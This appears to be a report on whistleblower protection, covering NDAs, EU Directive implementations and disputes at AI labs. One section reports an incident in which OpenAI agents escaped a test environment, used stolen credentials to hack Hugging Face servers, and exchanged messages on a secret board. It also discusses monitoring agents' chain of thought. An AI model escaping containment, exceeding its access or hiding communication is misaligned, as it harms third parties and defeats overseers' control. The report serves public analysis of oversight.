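Employers have good reasons to keep some things secret. A competitor could copy an insulin pump's design, and someone who obtained an AI lab's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) could run the model without its safeguards. KBR said in its confidentiality statement that secrecy protected the integrity of the investigation, which is reasonable, because witnesses who compare accounts may change them. Companies also hold private information about customers and staff. They may pay more for a settlement that ends the argument.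 Managers who trust their staff not to leak may also tell them more about risks.

Limits on NDAs can also have unwanted effects. Chen, Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Anti-Harassment Policy and the Startup Labor Market*, studied laws that weakened NDAs in sexual harassment cases. Affected start-ups hired fewer women and raised less venture capital, which the researchers link to greater perceived legal risk. These start-ups also promoted more women and lost more male managers, so the overall effect on women is hard to judge.

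These arguments support protecting designs, personal data and, for a time, the testimony in an investigation. They are much weaker as grounds for blocking a confidential report to a regulator. KBR kept its confidentiality statement and only had to add an exception for such reports. A waiver of whistleblower rewards is even harder to justify, because it doesn't protect any secret.

### Telling a regulator and telling the public

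An exception for regulators, often called a carve-out, lets an employee give information to an agency, while the NDA still prohibits disclosure to anyone else. For example, an engineer whose company had misled investors about its pumps could tell the SEC, but could not show the pumps' test results to a newspaper or to patients.

| Legal limit | Whom the person may tell | About what |
|---|---|---|
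| Rule 21F-17 | SEC staff | Possible securities violations |
| Defend Trade Secrets Act | Officials or a lawyer, in confidence; a court, under seal | Suspected violations of law |
| California's 2019 law | Anyone | Unlawful acts in the workplace |
| EU Directive | The company or an authority; the public under certain conditions | Breaches of the EU rules it covers |

A carve-out for reports to an agency is easier for companies to accept than public disclosure because the information can stay confidential. If the engineer has misread the results, the agency can close the file without competitors learning anything, whereas a newspaper article would already have revealed the secret. But the engineer depends on the agency to act. If it does nothing, the American carve-outs offer no further step, while the Directive eventually lets the engineer go public.

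Public speech also reaches people whom a regulator may never inform. Holstead, Huang and Pinto (2025), in *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News*, found that after states weakened NDAs, companies received more news coverage, particularly about legal issues and social responsibility. The articles became more negative and moved share prices more, so investors seem to have learned something from them. A right to speak only to regulators would have produced little of this coverage.

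A contract could allow some public speech that would hurt the company's reputation but not reveal its technology. For example, it could let the engineer say that the pumps had failed a safety test while keeping the design and the full data confidential.

All four limits in the table apply only when someone suspects a breach of the law or, under the Directive, of the law's purpose. If the pumps were dangerous but lawful, the American rules would probably leave the NDA in force. The engineer could then be in breach for warning patients, and perhaps even for warning a safety regulator.

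## Evaluations of the EU Directive

Many EU states have gone beyond the Directive's minimum standards, so an engineer there may be legally protected when reporting the insulin pumps even if they are dangerous but lawful. These states' laws are also a large-scale test of a system that gives insiders reporting channels and protection but generally no reward.

### Twenty-seven national laws

All 27 member states now have a law implementing the Directive, though only Malta, Portugal and Sweden met the December 2021 deadline. Estonia and Poland were last, in 2024, and the EU's Court of Justice fined six states for the delay. The table compares four of the laws, using the *Evaluation of the Whistleblower Protection Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2026) by the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an EU advisory body that represents employers, workers and other civil-society groups.

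| Country | What a report can be about | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Breaches of the EU rules, serious breaches of Danish law and "other serious matters" | Company channels must allow them |
| France | Breaches of any law, and threats or harm to the public interest even without a breach | Allowed |
| Latvia | Any violation that affects the public interest | Not accepted; reporters must give their name and address |
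| Romania | Breaches of EU or national law | Authorities must examine them if they contain enough information |

The engineer could therefore report lawful but dangerous pumps in France, probably in Denmark and perhaps not in Romania. But broad wording makes it harder to know in advance whether a report qualifies. Danish officials told the EESC that they sometimes have to ask specialist bodies whether a matter is serious enough, and that about a fifth of the reports they receive do not meet that standard.

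Other states have narrowed the Directive. According to the European Commission's *Implementation and application of Directive 2019/1937* (2024), several left out conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without breaking it, and several left out parts of the definition of reportable information, such as reasonable suspicions or breaches that are very likely to happen. These provisions would help most with a danger that the law does not yet cover.

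Member states disagree about anonymous reporting partly for historical reasons. *Evaluating European Whistleblower Protection* (Nowers and Terracol, 2026) notes that it is controversial in countries with an authoritarian past. Romania restricted anonymous reports at first, then relaxed the rules in 2023 under pressure from campaigners and the EU. Denmark's national scheme has an online portal that hides the reporter's identity completely. However, staff can't ask questions unless the reporter returns to the portal, and they close a significant proportion of cases for lack of information, which is also a problem for company hotlines.

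### The Commission's check and its evaluation

The Commission's 2024 report compared the Directive with the laws of 24 member states. It did not examine how the laws worked in practice, because most were too new. It found that all 24 states had adopted the main provisions but many had got important details wrong. Several required people to report internally first, although the Directive lets them go straight to an authority. Several weakened the reversed burden of proof, for instance by asking the worker for initial evidence that a dismissal was retaliation. One state reversed the burden for only two years, so an employer there could avoid it by waiting to retaliate until the period ended.

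Some of the mistakes affect NDAs. Several states protect people who break a secrecy agreement only if they meet added conditions, such as good faith. Most also narrowed the protection against lawsuits for defamation or for revealing trade secrets. An engineer in one of these states could still face an expensive lawsuit even if the NDA were void.

Civil-society groups are more critical than the Commission. The EU Whistleblowing Monitor's *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (2026) judges no state fully compliant, and notes that by April 2026 the Commission had taken no enforcement action over the content of the laws. Transparency International's *EU Whistleblower Protection* counts 25 of the 27 states that fall below the Directive's minimum in at least one of four areas: direct reporting to authorities, remedies, free advice and penalties. Both findings are compatible with the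 Commission's, since a state can adopt every main provision and still get one of them wrong.

The Commission is evaluating how the Directive works in practice and must report by the end of 2026. An early call for evidence drew 74 submissions, more than half of them from individual whistleblowers. Many of these whistleblowers described bad experiences, though people whose reports went smoothly have less reason to write to the Commission. A public consultation closed on 22 April 2026.

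Nowers and Terracol, who work for groups that campaign for whistleblowers, worry that the evaluation will lead to weaker rules. They expect businesses to ask the Commission to raise the threshold for mandatory internal channels from 50 workers to 250. They would rather the Commission enforced the Directive than changed it.

### Scores out of 20

In *Raising the Floor*, the Government Accountability Project (an American advocacy group) and the Whistleblowing International Network scored every member state's law, as it stood at the end of 2025, against 20 standards. A state received one point for substantially meeting a standard, half a point for partly meeting it and nothing otherwise. Scores averaged 14.2 and ranged from 10 for Germany to 18 for Cyprus and Romania. The table gives some of the standards and their components.

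| Standard | States that meet it | Partly | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad ban on retaliation | 24 | 1 | 2 |
| Ban on gag clauses | 22 | 4 | 1 |
| Protection for going public | 22 | 3 | 2 |
| Interim relief during a dispute | 13 | 4 | 10 |
| Independent reporting channels | 9 | 8 | 10 |
| Burden of proof on the employer | 9 | 4 | 14 |
| Penalties strong enough to deter | 8 | 8 | 11 |
| Restoration of job or status | 7 | 5 | 15 |
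| Protection for reports made as part of the job | 2 | 4 | 21 |

The laws are much better at forbidding retaliation than at remedying it. Almost all member states would prohibit a lab from dismissing an engineer for whistleblowing, but in 15 of them an engineer who was dismissed anyway would have no clear right to get the job back.

The last row may matter most for technical staff. If the engineer's job is to test pumps, telling a supervisor about a failed test is ordinary work, but in most states the law protects that report only if the engineer uses a prescribed channel. This lack of protection could affect many people, since most callers to the British advice line had first raised their concern inside the organisation, usually with a line manager.

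A score below 20 doesn't prove that a state has broken EU law, because the standards describe best practice and the Directive does not require all of them. The first standard, for example, rewards states that protect reports about national and EU law equally, which the Government Accountability Project acknowledges the EU has no power to impose. Nowers (2026), in *Six Years, Three Reports, One Verdict*, recalls that the Directive itself scored 16.5 out of 20 in an earlier global study, before the Government Accountability Project adapted the standards to it.

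The burden of proof is an example. Suppose the pump maker starts checking the engineer's expenses after the report, finds a small error and dismisses the engineer for it. The Government Accountability Project marks states down if the employer can win by showing "justified reasons", and thinks the employer should have to prove that the dismissal had no link to the report. That rule is sensible, because without it companies have a reason to investigate anyone who reports. But the Directive refers to "duly justified grounds", which Nowers and Terracol concede is ambiguous, so some states may have scored badly for following the text closely. This is also an argument for amending the text, although most campaigners oppose amending it.

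### Good laws and bad experiences

Romania shares the highest score, but Romanian civil-society groups told the EESC that they knew of no whistleblower who had won effective relief from retaliation in the country's courts. Judges tended to treat a dismissal as an ordinary staffing decision and to check only whether the paperwork was legal. Both accounts can be right, because the Government Accountability Project scores the design of laws rather than the outcomes of cases.

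The EESC studied how the Directive works in practice through visits to Denmark, France, Italy, Latvia and Romania, held in person or online in February and March 2026. It consulted 84 organisations in all, and 40 answered a questionnaire.

| Question | Yes | No | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has awareness of reporting increased? | 25 | 4 | 11 |
| Has reporting increased? | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Do reports regularly lead to action? | 19 | 4 | 17 |
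| Is support available to everyone who reports? | 14 | 13 | 13 |

Half of these organisations did not know whether reporting had increased, even though most had worked on whistleblowing cases. Only 11 of the 40 thought that authorities and courts enforced the anti-retaliation measures to at least a moderate extent.

Among organisations that gave an opinion, 75% rated external channels at least moderately trustworthy, and the same share did so for internal channels. The count was higher for external channels, at 24 compared with 18, because more organisations had no opinion about internal ones. The respondents included 13 public authorities, some of which may run external channels, and only four business or employer organisations. Their opinions are informed but can't stand in for a survey of workers.

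*How Effective Is Whistleblower Protection in the EU?* (Rebegea and Terracol, 2026), produced for Transparency International and the Whistleblowing International Network, covers all 27 member states and draws on court cases, official records and 19 national experts. It found that reinstatement was rare, compensation was often slow or capped, and many authorities lacked the power to stop retaliation. These findings agree with the Government Accountability Project's scores, but the two studies are not independent, because the network helped produce both and they share many experts.

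A third project, VoiceGuard, interviewed 16 whistleblowers and 32 professionals such as lawyers, judges and psychologists in six countries. As Nowers summarises it, companies typically responded first by discrediting the person, and retaliation began at once while courts took years. In Luxembourg, 60% of respondents felt protected from retaliation, against 12.5% in the other five countries. Nowers takes this as a sign that the Directive can work where the culture supports it. That may be true, but if the percentages cover only the 16 whistleblowers, 60% could mean three people out of five.

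### What national authorities count

France's Defender of Rights, an independent public body that advises and protects whistleblowers, received 519 whistleblower complaints in 2024 and more than 900 in 2025, according to Modern Ghana's *Whistleblowing is on the rise in France*. The Defender attributes part of the increase to greater awareness of the law. Latvia recorded 409 submissions in 2024, 4% more than in 2023. Denmark's national scheme passes about a third of its reports to other bodies, such as the police or the tax authority, and does not track what happens to them.

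Latvia has about 1.9 million people, so its 409 submissions come to roughly 215 per million. The SEC received about 11,000 tips in fiscal 2024, excluding those from its two serial filers, or about 32 per million Americans. These rates don't show that Latvians are nearly seven times as willing to report, because Latvia's total covers tax, health, building safety, the environment and much else, while the SEC's covers only securities law. The SEC also accepts tips from investors, competitors and people abroad, whereas a Latvian report has to arise from the person's work.

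The French figure is also different, because the Defender directs people to the right authority, certifies their status as whistleblowers and helps them if they suffer retaliation. Its complaints therefore presumably include people who have already reported elsewhere. People can also approach other bodies, since France has designated 41 authorities to receive reports. None of these totals includes reports that stay inside a company.

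The French and Latvian totals don't include a count of retaliation cases, which would be more useful than a count of reports. French officials and campaigners told the EESC that no official data cover all internal and external channels. In Denmark, people who asked to see the national data sent to the Commission were refused.

Three states had complete laws by the end of 2021, eight more declared theirs in 2022 and 13 in 2023. With better figures, researchers could have used these differences in timing as a natural experiment, comparing early and late states to see whether reporting rose, or wrongdoing fell, when protection began. The timing wasn't random, since a government that delays its law may also be slow to enforce it, but the comparison would still be more informative than a rising total in one country. The existing European evidence can't show how many extra reports protection produces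 without rewards.

### Penalties and support

Rebegea and Terracol found that penalties for breaking the whistleblower laws ranged from €15 to €1 million, and that authorities rarely imposed them. France allows fines of up to €60,000 and up to three years in prison for people who retaliate. Italy's anti-corruption authority can fine organisations roughly €10,000 to €50,000 for failings such as having no reporting channel or breaching confidentiality.

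Most of these sums are small for a large company. That is a serious weakness if protection works only alongside strong penalties, as the American research on workplace safety suggests. Prison may deter a manager more, because the company can't serve the sentence on the manager's behalf. But a French prosecutor would first have to bring a case and prove it.

Support for whistleblowers varies just as much between member states. Latvia offers state legal aid and exempts whistleblowers from court fees. French courts can order payments towards legal fees and living expenses while a case continues. Slovenia links its remedies to unemployment benefits, which looks promising because American workers filed more safety complaints after benefits rose. Romania's law has no comparable provision for financial help during a dispute. The Commission found that only a few states offered financial support,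 for instance to people whose finances had seriously deteriorated, and some provided psychological help.

Even a generous law needs organisations that can deliver the support it promises. French law provides for financial and psychological assistance, yet eight of the nine French organisations that answered the EESC's questionnaire thought support was not available to everyone who reports. All nine thought authorities and courts had too few resources. Charities without stable funding provide much of the practical help, and more people are asking them for it.

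### The argument over rewards

The Directive allows states to pay rewards, but French law defines a whistleblower as someone who reports "without direct financial consideration". An engineer who accepted payment for a report could therefore lose the law's protection. The phrase replaced a vaguer requirement that whistleblowers be disinterested, which an employer could have used against anyone with a grudge. A reporter's motives are irrelevant under the Directive, but French law still treats payment differently from other motives.

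The United Kingdom, which has left the EU, has debated rewards for whistleblowers more directly. In 2014 its two main financial regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, advised Parliament against them. The regulators had studied the American programmes and saw no evidence that money led to more or better disclosures. They also thought a programme would be costly and might undermine companies' internal channels.

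Much of the best evidence on these points appeared later. The American appeals-court rulings and the SEC's self-financing awards weaken the regulators' case on report quality and cost. The regulators' doubts about internal channels are harder to dismiss, because court records can't settle them.

In 2024 the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank on defence and security, argued for using rewards against economic crime. In November 2025 the British tax authority introduced a scheme that can pay informants 15–30% of the extra tax it collects, if their information brings in at least £1.5 million. The range resembles the SEC's, and so does the main limitation. Rewards depend on the money collected, so a warning about a dangerous pump would not qualify if it brought in no tax.

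## Disclosures and reporting channels at frontier AI labs

Staff at frontier AI labs who warn about a danger can usually expect no reward and only patchy legal protection. Public evidence of how labs treat them comes from a few disputes, mostly at OpenAI, in which the two sides give different accounts.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

When Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024, the company wanted him to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. He refused. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), an article arguing for stronger protection, refusing put nearly $2 million of his vested equity (company shares already earned) at risk. Even a 5% chance of losing that much is an expected loss of nearly $100,000.

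After the news site Vox reported on the agreements in May 2024, OpenAI promised to remove some of the more onerous language, according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the clause. If the company never did take back equity, the clause silenced people only by threat, like the unenforceable clauses in the NDA cases. It is hard to know how many people it silenced because, according to Vox, the agreement also forbade signers to mention that the agreement existed.

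That July, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the company's agreements required staff to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive whistleblower rewards (Improve the News, *OpenAI Whistleblowers Allege NDAs Prevent Airing of Safety Concerns*). The SEC had penalised other companies under Rule 21F-17 for similar terms. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process.

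Senator Warren and Representative Trahan also asked OpenAI for details of its whistleblower protections to judge whether the government needed to step in. In a letter published by Senator Schatz's office, senators pointed out that OpenAI required its suppliers to ban retaliation and provide whistleblower channels, and asked whether it did the same. They also asked to whom its channels reported, which matters when a complaint is about senior managers.

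### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them because those laws protect people who report illegal conduct, and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reprints the letter, which made four requests of AI companies. The table compares these requests with the older regimes.

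| Request | Nearest equivalent |
|---|---|
| Make no agreement that forbids criticism over risks, and don't punish such criticism by withholding vested money | Rule 21F-17, which covers only contact with the SEC |
| Provide a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body | Anonymous tips to the SEC through a lawyer |
| Let staff raise concerns about risks with the public, the board, regulators or an expert body, as long as they protect trade secrets | The EU Directive, but only for breaches and with conditions on going public |
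| Don't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed | The EU Directive's protection for going public |

The word "verifiably" in the second request matters because staff who don't trust a company have no reason to believe its promise not to trace hotline reports. Anonymity would be more convincing if a lawyer or an outside body held the reporter's name.

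The fourth request would be the hardest for a company to accept, because one angry employee could decide that the internal process had failed and publish confidential material. Under the Directive, the authority's deadline for acting determines whether the process has failed. If a lab set no deadline for answering reports, the lab and the employee would be left to argue about when the process had failed.

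All the signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. That fits the hotline figures, in which many people stay anonymous when they can. It also suggests that current staff didn't think the company's retreat on equity was enough to make them safe.

Platformer called the letter a Rorschach test, expecting readers to judge it by what they already thought of the AI safety movement. The signers described general risks and did not reveal any specific failed test or broken promise, so readers had little to check. But some signers were bound by the confidentiality agreements they were complaining about, and could not have been much more specific without violating those agreements.

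OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It also pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety and security committee led by board members, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

### Two earlier dismissals

OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024. Woo and Palazzolo, in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, got the company's reason from an unnamed person and could not establish what the two had supposedly leaked. Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety, later said the alleged leak was a document about safety measures, shared with outside researchers for comment. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI #8* that Aschenbrenner said such discussions were normal at OpenAI and that several dozen former colleagues had confirmed this.

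In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a planned "adult mode" and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues cite the case as an example of how labs silence insiders, but concede that it would be almost impossible to prove the firing was retaliation.

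The timing of the dismissal looks bad for OpenAI, but it can't establish whether the dismissal was retaliation. Safety executives often object to launches as part of their job, so almost any dismissal of one would come soon after an objection. Better evidence would be how the company had treated other managers facing similar accusations, and whether it began looking into the executive's conduct before or after she objected. OpenAI holds most of that evidence, and would have to produce some of it under the EU's reversed burden of proof if her objections counted as a report.

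### METR and the Hugging Face investigation

The largest dispute began with an accident in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI revealed the accident in July 2026. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

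OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Two of its researchers and Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, worked on OpenAI's premises for six days. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that thousands of agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a secret message board.

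The investigators published a 91-page analysis on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had limited them to events between 7 and 13 July. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR would want investigators in a fuller inquiry to ask whether the agents had tried to deceive people, whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour, and whether the planned fixes would work. Such an inquiry could take months and would require deep access to the company.

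Outside investigators can do some of what a whistleblower does, with the company's permission and within the limits it sets. They still depend on insiders to explain the systems and find the right records. At OpenAI, METR's technical contact was Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher.

Insiders were also limited in what they could have reported here, because OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face while the attack was happening. People can't use a hotline to report a danger that nobody has noticed, so a hotline can't replace automatic monitoring of the agents.

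### The October 2026 dismissals

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired Korbak and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation. A week later the three published a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to the bodies that oversee safety at the company.

OpenAI has given no detailed public reasons for the individual dismissals. The table shows what the researchers say the company told them, along with their replies. It draws on their letter, Forlini's article *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), and *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), a commentary Koch wrote with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah.

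| Researcher | Reason the company gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way Korbak communicated with METR | Talking to METR was the job, and Korbak tried to follow policies that were still changing |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | The work needed outside contact, senior people supported it, and Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing documents |
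| Wang | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI had given Wang access for recruiting and failed to remove it on request; Wang opened the email by accident and reported this within minutes |

Balesni's outside contacts were about an agreement between companies to keep their models "monitorable". Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act, and people can read it for signs of bad behaviour. The three researchers believe this is becoming harder with newer models.

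OpenAI says an investigation found a pattern of misconduct. Its first statement, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026), accused the three of mishandling sensitive information "outside established company procedures". After they published their letter, OpenAI called their conduct a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Forlini notes that the company did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

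The researchers deny giving information to The Information, a news site that published an article about the company's Astra model on 1 September. They argue that the article damaged their work on monitoring. They had also heard rumours about a board-level memo that someone had shared, but wrote that OpenAI never raised this with them, so they had no chance to respond.

Three weeks later, on 22 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that security staff had asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones. According to EconoTimes' summary of the report, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026), some of the researchers had set messages to disappear in chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI considered Signal unapproved for this purpose but did not present its use as the only reason for the firings.

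### Weighing the two accounts

Both sides could be largely right. Talking to METR was clearly part of Korbak's job, but someone with permission to talk to an auditor can still tell the auditor too much. To judge whether Korbak did, an outsider would need to know what was shared, what the rules said on that date, and whether OpenAI had tolerated the same conduct in others, none of which is public.

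The disappearing messages are also ambiguous. They could suggest that the researchers were hiding something, but many people in security use them routinely, and Greenblatt was one of the investigators the company had invited in. Whatever the motive, deleting the messages removed evidence that might have cleared the researchers.

Two of the three had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, which looks suspicious, but people who deal with outsiders also have many more opportunities to break rules about sharing information. Suppose that 50 of a company's 1,000 staff regularly discuss sensitive material with outsiders, and that each is 40 times as likely as any other employee to break such a rule. Those 50 would commit about two-thirds of the violations, so even an employer that applied its rules fairly would mostly dismiss people like them. An employer that wanted to get rid of them could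 also easily find a violation.

Wang's case differs from the other two because, by Wang's own account, it concerned an executive's email rather than contact with outside evaluators. This gives some support to OpenAI's description of a general problem with sensitive information. But if Wang's account is complete, opening one email by accident and reporting it at once is a weak reason to fire someone.

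Korbak and colleagues' strongest complaint is about the process. Korbak says OpenAI gave the reason verbally and had a security guard escort Korbak out. The company may have good reasons not to publish details, including its former employees' privacy and the risk of a lawsuit, but it could still give each person a written explanation and a chance to respond before an independent reviewer.

Clear reasons would also matter to the staff who remain. In the earlier inequality, people respond to what they believe about *q*, the extra chance of retaliation, accurate or not. A researcher who knows that a colleague lost their job for sending a particular document can avoid sending such documents, but one who knows only that the colleague talked to METR will start to see every conversation with METR as dangerous. The 2024 dispute over Aschenbrenner's document concerned the same line between consulting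 outsiders and leaking. More than two years later, Korbak and colleagues were still asking OpenAI to define that line clearly.

Ordinary whistleblower protection may not have helped any of the three. They were doing safety work, much of it with people outside the company who had no official power, and they do not describe reporting a violation to a regulator. Similarly, most EU countries' laws don't fully protect reports that staff make as part of their job.

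The researchers also feared that their dismissals would become an excuse to reduce outside scrutiny. Altman had publicly endorsed "employee-like access" for independent evaluators on 12 September. Shortly before the firings, OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord that included working with an outside auditor or evaluator. EconoTimes reported on 23 October that OpenAI was finalising contracts with outside assessors, but gave no date. The existence of these contracts will probably matter less than how freely staff can talk to the assessors.

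### Leaving instead of reporting

Other insiders have resigned and made their concerns public. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk afterwards. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

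An internal channel may not have been able to deal with Coxon's concern. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally puts the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but considers current models low-risk. People can roughly agree on how dangerous the technology may become and still disagree about whether a responsible company should build it. A hotline can pass on a report that someone falsified a test, but an investigator can't uphold or dismiss an objection to the company's whole strategy.

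Earlier departures had more specific causes. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that staff who tried to publish research on the risks of advanced AI had met a "chilling effect", and that the communications and lobbying teams had gained influence over what staff could publish. Suchir Balaji left OpenAI in August 2024 after concluding that its model training broke copyright law, according to a New York Times interview cited by Fortune (2024). OpenAI maintains that its use of training data is lawful. Balaji's concern was at least about a breach of law, but copyright owners normally enforce copyright through their own lawsuits, so there was no obvious agency to receive a tip or pay a reward.

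Resigning has some advantages over reporting. Employees who resign choose when they leave, avoid being fired for alleged misconduct and may be able to speak more freely, especially since OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement terms. But they are certain to lose their salary, and they also lose access to the company, so they can't report it if managers later remove a safeguard. If the most worried employees are the most likely to leave, the lab also keeps fewer of the people who would notice such changes.

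### What labs promise their staff

The companies' published promises differ mainly in what staff may report and who receives the report. OpenAI has described its integrity hotline as anonymous. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised staff a way to report breaches of the policy anonymously to the executive responsible for it, a route to the board for reports about that executive, and protection from retaliation. Microsoft's February 2025 Frontier Governance Framework let employees raise concerns about the framework or about AI governance in general through the company's ordinary channels, anonymously if they wished.

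Microsoft's wording covers more subjects, while Anthropic's gave staff a clearer way to avoid reporting to the person they might be complaining about. Google DeepMind and Meta, like Microsoft, belong to listed groups, which must accept anonymous complaints about accounting. Such a channel is more useful to an accountant who finds false revenue than to a researcher who thinks a model is unsafe.

A channel that accepts only reports of breaches of a company's safety policy can miss dangers the policy doesn't mention, just as a whistleblower law that covers only lawbreaking can miss dangers that are legal. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to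 look for previously unknown risks. A researcher who discovered a new kind of danger might therefore have no breach to report.

The same study suggests that some reports would have no independent person to go to. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, although Anthropic scored 75%. Seven of the 12 companies scored 0% for involving internal auditors. Most labs could improve a good deal by copying others, since the median score for risk governance as a whole was 20%, and a company that copied the best practice found anywhere in the group would score 75%. Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, which may be better or worse than what a company does.

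Evidence from older channels suggests several further promises that a lab could make with little effort. It could adopt the EU Directive's deadlines for acknowledging and answering reports. It could let anonymous reporters exchange messages with an investigator, and let anyone who gets no answer appeal to a board member who does not manage the product. It could also publish yearly counts of reports, outcomes and retaliation complaints, which would help staff decide whether to trust the channel or avoid it.

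### Help from outside the companies

A few organisations now support AI insiders directly. Karl Koch founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative, whose Third Opinion service lets insiders put questions anonymously to independent experts without revealing confidential information. A researcher can use it before deciding whether to report a worrying result, then drop the matter if the result has an innocent explanation or report with more confidence if it is serious. In the earlier formula, the service should reduce *M*, mistaken reports, and raise *r*, the share of real problems that someone reports.

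Amber Scorah co-founded Psst, a nonprofit that runs an encrypted online safe where insiders can deposit information and wait to see whether others raise the same concern. If three of the five people who knew about a problem come forward together, their accounts support each other, and a manager can't easily dismiss the concern as coming from one disgruntled employee. The method works less well when only one person knows about the problem.

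Neither service can order a company to stop a launch or reinstate an employee. Contacting them may also be risky, since OpenAI's security staff reportedly examined messages between its researchers and an outside safety expert. Insiders would be wise to speak to a lawyer first and to avoid using work devices to make contact.

### What a handful of disputes can show

Public disputes mostly reveal cases in which something went wrong, while concerns that were handled well stay private. Suppose one lab receives 200 safety concerns a year and mishandles 2% of them, while another receives 20 and mishandles 20%. Each mishandles four. If half of those become public, outsiders see two disputes at each lab, although the second is ten times as likely to mishandle a concern.

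These cases do not show that OpenAI's channels are worse than those of Google DeepMind, Meta or Microsoft, although they may be worse. OpenAI receives more press attention than most companies and has employed many safety researchers who are willing to speak publicly. A lab whose staff were too frightened to complain would also have fewer disputes.

Petitions give a broader view of staff opinion. Korbak and colleagues mention *Pacing the Frontier*, which 394 OpenAI employees signed. *AI company employees petition US government for regulation* (Washenko, 2026) reports that about a thousand workers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies signed a petition in July 2026. Many insiders are evidently willing to take a position alongside hundreds of others, but this doesn't show whether they know how their company's hotline works or would use it alone to report a manager. Labs could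 find out through an anonymous survey, and repeat it after an event such as the October dismissals to see whether trust had fallen.

Single cases are better evidence of what can happen than of how often it happens. OpenAI's exit agreements show that a leading lab could require departing employees to promise silence or risk losing millions of dollars of equity they had already earned, and that press coverage could make it back down within weeks. The October dismissals show that a lab can fire people who work with its outside investigators and give little explanation.

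## AI whistleblower laws and bills

Lawmakers have begun to write protections for people who report dangers at AI labs. Older whistleblower laws mostly cover reports of lawbreaking, so the main question about the newer ones is whether they also protect an employee who reports a danger when no law has been broken.

The table compares two state laws, the EU rules and the main federal bill. The California column follows the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), and the federal column follows the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792).

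| | California: SB 53 | New York: Labor Law section 740 | EU: AI Act and Whistleblower Directive | Federal bill: S. 1792 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | In force for all industries | Covers AI Act breaches since August 2026 | Introduced in May 2025, not law |
| Who has protection | Staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents; all employees if they report lawbreaking | Current and former employees, individual contractors | Staff, contractors, applicants, former staff and others | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
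| What they may report | Danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk; breaches of SB 53 | Lawbreaking; a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Breaches of the AI Act, or acts that defeat its purpose | Breaches of federal law; failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger; security lapses that could let someone obtain advanced AI |
| To whom | State Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | Supervisors; public bodies, normally after telling the employer | The company, an authority or the AI Office; the public under certain conditions | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers, colleagues able to act |
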